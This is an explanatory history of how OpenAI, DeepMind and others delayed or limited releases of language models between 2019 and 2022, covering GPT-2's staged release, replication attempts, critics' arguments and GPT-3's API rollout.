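# How AI labs held back models while ahead, from GPT-2 to the ChatGPT launch

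## What a lab holds back when it does not release a model

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, each trained language models that they could have released to the public but held back for a time. The period ended when OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and rivals responded within months. These are early and fairly well documented cases of developers that were ahead of most competitors and could choose how fast to move. To judge them, it helps to know what a lab has when it decides to delay a release.

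### Language models and their weights

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris", although no programmer entered that fact.

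A language model stores the facts it has learned, in some diffuse form, in its weights. Modern language models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and the weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of setting the weights. Developers run enormous quantities of data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. For a leading model, this now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

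The models of 2019 to 2022 were smaller and cheaper, but training them also produced a file of numbers, called weights. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had about 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards. Much of the argument about release is about the weights because the file costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy.

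### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI attributed this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

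Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

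The contractors preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Between models of equal size, they chose the RLHF version about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only text the user supplied, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. The new models still made simple mistakes, and the scores reflect the preferences of one small group of raters.

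Ouyang and colleagues also noted that the untuned GPT-3 could already do some of the same tasks, such as answering questions about code, if the user worded the prompt carefully. Much of the ability was there before RLHF made it convenient to use. A lab can therefore hold a base model whose abilities few outsiders have seen and turn it into an assistant using far less compute than the original training took. Ability that exists in trained models but has not yet reached users is called an overhang, and users can gain access to it suddenly.

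An assistant needs a few more parts to become a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A company may have the model and choose not to build the rest.

### Forms of release

A lab can release a model to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks systems from those known only to a few employees to those whose weights, data and code anyone can download. Six forms of release cover most of what labs did with their language models from 2019 to 2022.

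| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that the model exists | Everything |
| Paper only | A description and test results, sometimes detailed enough to help others build a similar model | The weights and all use of the model |
| Limited demo | A trial for selected people or on selected tasks | The weights, the choice of users, the power to end the trial |
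| API access | Use of the model from the customer's own software, through the developer's servers | The weights, records of use, the power to cut off a customer |
| Consumer product | A finished application for anyone who signs up | The weights, the filters, the power to withdraw the product |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself, to run and alter | Often the training data and code, but no power of recall |

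Whether API access or a consumer product is the more open form of release is debatable. Solaiman ranks a hosted application such as ChatGPT as less open than an API, because an API lets outsiders probe and adapt the model more freely. That ranking is better for judging what researchers or attackers could do. More people can use a consumer product, so ranking it as more open is better for judging how long the public had to wait.

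A paper-only release keeps the model from the public but gives competitors a good deal of information. Solaiman counts technical papers and training code among the components that ease replication, in which an outside group trains a model of similar design and ability. A lab that publishes its methods but withholds its weights delays ordinary users more than it delays a rival with money and engineers.

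Developers can also move along the scale over time. In a staged release, such as OpenAI's of GPT-2, the developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and studies the effects between stages. Companies now often widen the audience in steps instead. Google, in a disclosure quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), describes starting with internal testing, then adding trusted outside testers, then opening a model to a small portion of its users. Developers can reverse every step except publishing the weights, because nobody can recall copies already in circulation. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure in its own right. Even a developer that is only unsure about harm has some reason to start at the closed end of the scale and observe the effects before opening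 access further.

All this makes it hard to call a whole company open or closed. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It kept the weights of its stronger model, GPT-5, private and sold access through an API and ChatGPT.

### Waiting to release and waiting to build

A lab practises release restraint when it chooses to delay or limit outside access to a model it has already trained, and development restraint when it chooses to delay or limit the training of more capable models. It can do either without the other. For example, while the public waits for a finished model, the lab's researchers can study it, use it and train its successor.

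Keeping a strong enough model in-house may even speed up development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies may cut back outside releases for competitive gain, because one of the most valuable uses of an advanced system is to automate the company's own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because what a company does with its best systems today helps decide which systems the public sees later, and when. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected public deployment.

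The language models of 2019 to 2022 could do much less of a lab's work, so secrecy gave labs less of this advantage then. The distinction still applies to them. A nine-month wait for the public is no evidence that work inside the lab paused for nine months. Release restraint directly produces access delay, the extra time the public waits for a kind of model because a developer withheld it. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this delay affects only people who have no other way to get a comparable model.

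Current policy proposals also differ in whether they restrict deployment or training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) giving the US government the power to block the deployment of a model that outside testing shows to be too dangerous. Such a rule applies to a model that already exists. It might discourage a company from training a model it could not sell, but it does not forbid the training.

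Outsiders can also observe restraint in release more easily than restraint in development, because a release has a date and a postponed training run usually leaves no public trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about systems that companies use only internally. Claims that a lab held back development therefore rest largely on the lab's own word and on inference from the dates of later models.

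### Being ahead in research and being ahead in products

A research lead is the time a rival would need to match a developer's best model. A product lead means being ahead in what people use. One company may keep the better model in its laboratory while another wins customers with a weaker one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, similarly separates a country's lead in model intelligence from its leads in domestic adoption and global distribution. It argues that a country with somewhat weaker models could still gain the advantage by putting them to use faster.

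A lab that holds back a model can keep its research lead but lose its product lead. It may eventually lose some of its research lead too, because users supply data. Most of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for RLHF came from customers of OpenAI's API. For the first version, contractors had to write the prompts themselves, because API users seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. A lab without outside users has to invent or buy the data that a competitor collects from its customers.

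### Three motives for holding back

Labs most readily cite fear of misuse as their reason for withholding a model. OpenAI gave this reason for holding back the larger versions of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as possible misuses. The concern is that people will harm others with the model, whether they use it as intended or against its rules.

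A company may also hold back a model to protect its reputation or its existing business. The same OpenAI report describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter. Users fed it offensive phrases until it repeated them, and Microsoft withdrew the bot and apologised. Much of the harm was to Microsoft itself. A firm with a trusted brand has more to lose from such an episode than a start-up, and a firm that earns money from an older product may hesitate to launch something that replaces it. A company may also want to keep commercial secrets, which outsiders can mistake for caution.

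The remaining motive is fear of starting a race, which might lead a lab to hold back even a good product. A successful launch shows competitors what is possible and that customers want it. Each competitor then feels pressure to move faster or check less because the others may move first. Anthropic expects close competition between American and Chinese labs to lead to quicker releases with less safety work beforehand.

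These motives can coexist in one company, but they should lead to different conduct later. Fear of misuse should ease when tests are reassuring or safeguards improve, and also when somebody else releases a comparable model, since withholding then protects nobody. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned partly in this way in 2019, when they wrote that motivated actors could replicate GPT-2's results whether or not OpenAI released the full model. Fear for reputation depends on what customers will forgive, so a rival's popular but flawed product can give a company that was waiting a reason to hurry. Fear of starting a race no longer applies once another company has started one.

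A rival's launch may thus end all three kinds of waiting at once, so a lab's motive is easier to see in what else it does. A lab that feared misuse should keep paying for tests and filters after launch, while one that feared embarrassment has reason to fix whatever embarrasses it but little reason to withhold a model that is polished, profitable and dangerous. Such models matter most for the future, and a lab's record of holding models back to protect its brand is almost no evidence that it would hold back one of these.

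Labs' own explanations warrant some skepticism, because concern about misuse sounds better than concern about advertising revenue. A lab's actions when its circumstances changed are usually better evidence of its motives than its announcements.

### The assumption that a leader will slow down

Several prominent arguments about AI policy rest on the idea that whoever is ahead can use some of that lead to work on safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy American lead over China would leave room to "cash in" parts of it, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin. Amodei made a similar argument in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said that if the United States were two years ahead,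 "maybe we can spend six months" on making its systems safe, but added that the plan might be futile.

The argument has two steps. The first, that a longer lead makes it easier to delay, is hard to dispute. The second, that the leader will choose to delay, is a prediction about behaviour. In September 2026, with American models still ahead, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" on the grounds that China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Defenders of the argument can reply that a lead of some months is less comfortable than the one they have in mind.

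The years 2019 to 2022 offer some evidence on whether a developer that is ahead will use its lead to go more carefully. This evidence is about companies, while the policy arguments are mostly about countries. It also comes largely from labs holding back releases, whereas a six-month delay in the middle of rapid progress would mean holding back development. How far restraint in releasing models is evidence of restraint in developing them depends on what each lab withheld, why, and what its researchers were doing in the meantime.

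## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which its researchers found by following links that users of the forum site Reddit had shared and voted up. GPT-2 was similar in design to the lab's first GPT model, but it had more than ten times as many weights and was trained on more than ten times as much text.

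OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes an uneven system. GPT-2 set records on several standard tests without training on those tasks. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier system and over 92% for people. Given the start of a news story, it could carry on for a page in a suitable style. It also repeated itself, changed the subject without reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On topics common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

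### What OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It also let selected news outlets try a demo, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

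OpenAI said it staged the release because GPT-2 could be misused, for example to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, post abusive or faked content on social media, or produce spam and phishing messages. People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program that writes passable text for almost nothing could let a handful of people do the work of hundreds.

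In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results and publish them. The lab believed that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It wrote that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". It proposed no such control and did not claim to be restraining development as well as release.

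Newspapers shortened OpenAI's explanation. The day after the announcement, the Independent published Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". It cites "concerns about malicious applications", calls the decision an experiment and adds that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The press version was predictable, because refusing to release a model over fears of misuse implies that OpenAI thought it might be dangerous.

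OpenAI said that it did not know whether GPT-2 was dangerous, and that AI researchers would eventually need to settle what to publish and when, a subject that people in biotechnology and computer security had long debated. If OpenAI had called the model dangerous, an uneventful release nine months later would have been strong evidence that it was wrong. Since it claimed only to be uncertain, a fair test is whether it used the delay to learn how dangerous the model was.

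### Four releases in nine months

In its February post, OpenAI gave no plan for releasing the rest of GPT-2 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the staged release in May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of the lab's earlier stance. The sizes below are OpenAI's corrected counts, as it had first announced the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million weights.

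| Date (2019) | Version released | What came with it | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Technical paper, code for generating text | Concern about what people might do at scale with the full model |
| May | 355 million | Large samples of text from all four sizes, a simple detector | Much lower risk than the full model; many others could already train something similar |
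| August | 774 million | Technical report, template for a model-sharing agreement | No misuse found, several good uses seen |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, a document describing the model's biases | Little gain in credibility over the August version; no strong evidence of misuse |

In May OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed: how easily different users could get coherent text out of each model size, how much work a person still had to do, when others were likely to replicate and publish such a model, what people were already doing with the small version, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also consulted outside experts. OpenAI did not publish a formula for combining these factors and said it remained uncertain about some of them.

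OpenAI wrote that the "evolving replication landscape" had informed its release decision, because many groups could by then train a model like the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A lab that reasons this way holds a model back only until its rivals can build a similar one.

In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. According to OpenAI, research on how readily people believed machine-written news had made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. But its monitoring had found no attempts at malicious use, and outside programmers had built tools for completing code and correcting grammar. OpenAI said it would probably release the full model in a few months, unless a research partner's findings or some misuse changed its mind.

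By November, other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its schedule to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, preventing misuse was a weak reason for the last months of delay. OpenAI was mostly demonstrating a procedure it hoped developers of stronger models would use.

### What the delay allowed researchers to learn

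Between stages, OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with four research groups under legal agreements. A team at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked on fine-tuned versions of the model. The other two studied deception and extremism.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her co-author Miles McCain asked members of the public to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which synthetic articles the readers saw. In one round, Solaiman and colleagues explain, each model continued a real article 20 times and the researchers kept the three or four most readable attempts, to imitate a disinformation operation in which staff pick the best output. The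 72% figure therefore reflects how credible GPT-2's articles were after human selection, and is poor evidence about the model's unselected output.

Kreps and McCain then ran a test without the editor. They used each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 to generate 300 stories, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, how accurate and how clear it was on separate scales of 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

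The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first gap was statistically significant. The full model still seemed to produce more very convincing stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving full marks on all three scales, compared with 14 for the next size down. Many readers could not follow the stories' logic, and one complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several suspected "fake news", but no reader suggested that a machine had written the text, and some who noticed errors explained them away.

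OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full one. This was reasonable, since the 774-million version was already public. But it also shows a weakness of staged release. When OpenAI compares each model with the last one released, small steps can add up to an increase that would have looked large if taken at once. The score rose significantly, by 0.84 points, from the May version to the November version.

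A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model quickly learned the vocabulary and positions of each ideology and could produce fairly consistent propaganda. The researchers had no good way to score ideology directly, so they counted distinctive words and tested whether a program could sort the texts by topic. Anyone who has the model's weights can do the same fine-tuning, so the finding is relevant to the decision to publish them.

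OpenAI's own contribution was mainly on detection. Its best detector told GPT-2's writing from human writing about 95% of the time, in a test with equal numbers of each. At that accuracy, most flagged posts would be false alarms on a website where few posts are machine-written. If 1% of a million posts came from a model, and the detector were right about 95% of posts of either kind, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, the lower end of what OpenAI thought a working system would probably need, about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written. Adversaries could also make detection harder by changing how they drew text from the model or by training it on new material. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%.

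### No strong evidence of misuse

OpenAI also monitored public forums for misuse of GPT-2, and by November it reported no strong evidence of any. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, and a small number of explicit plans, but no code or documentation showing that anyone had followed through. Most of the people discussing misuse understood little about machine learning. The discussion, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to press coverage of the February announcement, had declined by mid-May.

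This is decent evidence about amateurs who discuss their plans in public, but much weaker evidence about skilled criminals and governments, as the report acknowledges. OpenAI did not have the resources to track the most capable groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. For most of the nine months, few outsiders had the full model, so the monitoring mainly recorded what people did with smaller versions, which OpenAI had released because it thought they were less dangerous. A lack of incidents under those conditions could mean either that the caution was unnecessary or that it worked.

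When OpenAI named four possible misuses of GPT-2 in February, it did not know how convincing readers would find the model's news stories or how well a detector would work. The delay gave it time to measure both by November, but it had learned far less about how much harm the full model would do once public.

### How quickly others could copy it

OpenAI did not know how long its lead was. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement they were unsure whether other labs would develop and publish similar systems, or how soon. Afterwards they mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had got, because researchers tend to keep results private until a paper is ready.

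Within a day, Jeremy Howard, an outsider who had helped develop methods that such models use, made a good estimate of what it would take to train a model like GPT-2. The first GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he reasoned that a model ten times larger should need 80 processors for a month (Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*). Renting them would have cost about $50,000 at the time, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for about $20,000. Howard expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months.

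By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet published a full-size model. Much of what the public knows about replicating GPT-2 comes from two attempts by students.

In the spring of 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, worked on replicating GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he says he worked about 200 hours on the project and spent €600 to €800 of his own money. Google has a programme that gives researchers time on its specialised AI chips, and it provided this expensive part for free. Leahy announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-weight model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, and he argued for releasing it in an essay of about 11,000 words.

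OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once. He spoke for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu from the lab, and found them respectful but was not persuaded. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, then gave him the argument that changed his mind. As Leahy tells it in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, GPT-2 mattered less than some later model that really would be dangerous. Researchers would need an accepted habit of waiting by then, and it could not form if colleagues overrode every delay they disagreed with. Without it, he wrote, there would be "a race to the bottom in terms of safety precautions". Leahy still stood by most of his original case for publishing this particular model.

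Leahy's model turned out to be a poor copy of GPT-2. In an *Addendum* he compared the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model wrote as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still withheld it, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would undercut his message. In the online discussion, one commenter called the gesture purely symbolic. Leahy gave up little by withholding such a weak model, but his argument for restraint did not depend on how good the model was.

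Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, decided the other way. Later in August, about two months before OpenAI released its own model, their group released all 1.5 billion weights of its copy. *OpenGPT-2* reports scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, close to Howard's figure, and Google again provided the machines. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, but that since two beginners had copied it, many others could, and the public might as well have it to build defences. Leahy had talked with OpenAI, but Gokaslan and Cohen got no answer when they tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions.

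In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, the chip maker Nvidia trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many. OpenAI announced the far larger GPT-3 in 2020. The 2019 documents contain no evidence that any lab postponed a training run because of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2.

### The labs that followed OpenAI's example

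A few developers copied OpenAI's caution about release. In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model like GPT-2 that wrote fake news articles on request. They at first withheld the larger versions, gave some researchers early access and studied how to detect the model's output. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, published a chatbot demo built on GPT-2 but decided not to release its large model. In August the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator with 345 million weights, and noted that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size.

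AI21's choice shows how such a norm can work among competitors. Each lab could release no more than others had already published, so none had to fear being the only one to look timid. The norm lasted only months. It also covered only model weights, and other materials became public. Gokaslan and colleagues built OpenGPT-2 by modifying Grover's code and found that they could reuse most of Grover's training settings unchanged.

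To make the practice more lasting, OpenAI worked on publication guidelines with the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and research groups, and published its legal agreement for sharing the model as a template. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that labs tell each other more about unreleased work, since the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what the others do. They also reported that each sharing agreement had needed detailed negotiation and that every extra partner increased the chance of a leak.

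### The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

Most academics in the field disliked the February decision. By Howard's summary, they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract publicity. OpenAI made the reaction worse by giving reporters a demo while researchers had to wait. Howard rejected the first complaint. The method was mostly an enlarged version of earlier work, but he argued that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that something can be done at all. If he was right, OpenAI gave its competitors valuable information on the first day by showing them that a bigger model of a known design, trained on more text, would be much better.

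The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, had published articles on both sides. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended OpenAI, accepts that GPT-2 resembled models already in circulation but stresses how large the improvement was. On a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 (lower is better), compared with 99 for the previous best system and about 1 or 2 for people.

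*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), by the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang in The Gradient, made the fullest case for release. Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from technologies that deceive. He argued that society can only restrict the first kind, but that the second kind loses most of its power once people know about it. Few people treat a photograph as proof, for example, because everybody has heard of Photoshop. Zhang also thought that withholding the model would harm research, which had advanced quickly because scientists could build on each other's code and check each other's claims. And he thought none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

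The comparison with Photoshop is stronger for forged news than for spam, which is a nuisance because of its volume and which even a sceptical public has to sort through. Zhang accepted that a short wait between announcement and release might sometimes be sensible, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date. This suggestion was useful because a date would have answered the suspicion that the lab was simply turning secretive, though it would have left OpenAI less free to react to what it learned.

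Other critics argued that withholding the model mainly hurt those defending against misuse. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output, so the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented copying. The Grover team had found something similar. OpenAI's later tests partly contradicted this. A detector built from RoBERTa, a public model of a different type, outperformed one built from a GPT-2 of equal size. Training the RoBERTa detector required examples of GPT-2's writing, but in May OpenAI had published large samples from every version, including those it was withholding. Researchers could therefore work on detection without the weights, though less freely than if they could generate and alter the text themselves.

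OpenAI mainly defended the staged release of GPT-2 as practice for handling risky research. Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people who one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any mental task as well as a person, will need examples of how to handle such research. If none exist, he said, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

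### Second thoughts at OpenAI and after

Five years later Clark, by then at Anthropic, revisited the episode in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far, he added, was filling the web with low-grade text to make money, which nobody at OpenAI had listed.

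Clark traced part of the error to asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, when few groups in the world had that much skill. Abuse became common only when companies offered simple interfaces that anyone could use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an easy public service for generating text could enable unskilled attackers. If so, a model's danger depends a good deal on how easy it is to use, and a raw file of weights was hard to use in 2019.

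He also partly agreed with critics who had found the threat analysis thin. OpenAI had tested whether people believed synthetic news articles, but it had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation, for example, and this made its fears harder to trust.

Clark thought the strategy had backfired by encouraging replication. He suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the lab wrong. Even if he is right, that is no argument for publishing, since publication would have given everyone the model on the first day. A stronger worry is that the effort to copy GPT-2 may have taught people how to build such models. Leahy had never worked with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, before he set out to copy it, and he later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that trains language models and gives them away.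 EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* calls it futile to try to keep such models from bad actors and cites Leahy's own writing in support.

Clark concluded from this that people who can imagine a risk are bad at guessing when it will arrive and how severe it will be, so they should be slow to base policy on it. He had become wary of proposals to license AI developers or restrict open models, rules that could have applied to his own employer. He still fully endorsed only one part of the 2019 announcement, its call for governments to monitor what AI systems can do.

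In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. The company attributed this to a mistaken expectation that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, which made it sensible to practice caution on weak systems. It now expected gradual progress, in which a developer learns by releasing models and watching what happens.

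Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. According to Nolan, he wrote that no part of the decision assumed a sudden jump, and that releasing GPT-2 step by step was an early case of the same approach OpenAI now favoured. He feared the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

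The 2019 documents support Brundage on the main point. The February announcement is about misuse of language models and what researchers should publish, and it does not mention a sudden leap. OpenAI's later account also has some basis, since Clark described GPT-2 at the time as practice for AGI. Brundage's description of a step-by-step release fits May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had not said there would be another step.

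### The price of a GPT-2 today

Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculated that by 2024, with better chips and methods, the same training would cost about $250.

The cost of training a model that matches GPT-2's test scores has kept falling. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's chips. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), he reported beating GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on a single server, for about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Within a week the public leaderboard of nanochat, Karpathy's open-source training program, listed a time of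 2.76 hours. These figures cover only the final training run, not the years of published research that made the faster training possible. The new model also matches GPT-2's test scores but is a different model.

Falling costs are a strong objection to any plan to keep a fixed level of ability scarce for a decade, but a weaker objection to a nine-month delay. If costs were already falling at the average rate in 2019, replicating GPT-2 cost about half as much in November as in February. That drop made little difference to the groups that had already replicated it.

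## GPT-3, Gopher and the copying of withheld language models, 2020 to 2022

On 28 May 2020, less than seven months after finishing its release of GPT-2, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with much the same design and 175 billion weights. Training it took about ten times as much computing as earlier language models. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could often do tasks it had not been specifically trained for. OpenAI withheld the weights and, unlike with GPT-2, set out no stages for releasing them. On 11 June, it offered access to the model through an API, its first commercial product.

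### Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights

In the post announcing the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights, whereas a small business could afford an API. OpenAI could also cut off API customers who misused the models.

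The argument about size supports offering an API, but it is a poor reason to withhold the weights, since a developer can offer an API and release the weights too. The argument about misuse is stronger. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it and how open-ended it was. The company worried most about products that let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and preferred those in which a person checked the output or the software limited the output's length or topic. It said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

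Revenue was likely to make the withholding last longer. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 while it studied misuse, which was a temporary reason. A company that earns money from exclusive control of a model has a reason to keep the weights private for as long as customers pay, whatever it learns about misuse.

### Seventeen months of widening access

OpenAI began with a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Applicants filled in a form about their background and reasons for applying. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* describes a waiting list of tens of thousands, from which OpenAI admitted developers in batches. Tens of thousands also applied to a separate programme for academics, which OpenAI started with very few researchers.

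By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, VentureBeat reported. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and its reviews of applications. It still banned several kinds of content, such as adult material and text for political campaigns.

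Besides better safeguards, competition may have influenced OpenAI's decision. In August 2021 AI21 Labs had announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model almost the same size as GPT-3, and sold access through its own API, so customers now had an alternative. OpenAI's November post did not mention competitors, and there is no direct evidence that they affected the decision.

*OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) quotes Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, as saying that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it", and reports that he thought the company deserved praise for giving up money. The same article notes that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence almost immediately and built GPT-3 into its own products. OpenAI was therefore doing business with Microsoft while it restricted access for thousands of small developers.

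OpenAI learned things from running the API that it could not have learned if it had withheld GPT-3 entirely. After about two years, it wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". OpenAI had searched public forums for signs of GPT-2 abuse, but with GPT-3 it could monitor what its own customers did.

### Gopher's silent year

DeepMind, a London AI lab owned by Google's parent company, had by then trained a stronger model without telling the public. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes this model, Gopher, which has 280 billion weights. DeepMind trained it for 920 hours (about 38 days) in November and December 2020, and announced it on 8 December 2021, between 11 and 12 months after training ended.

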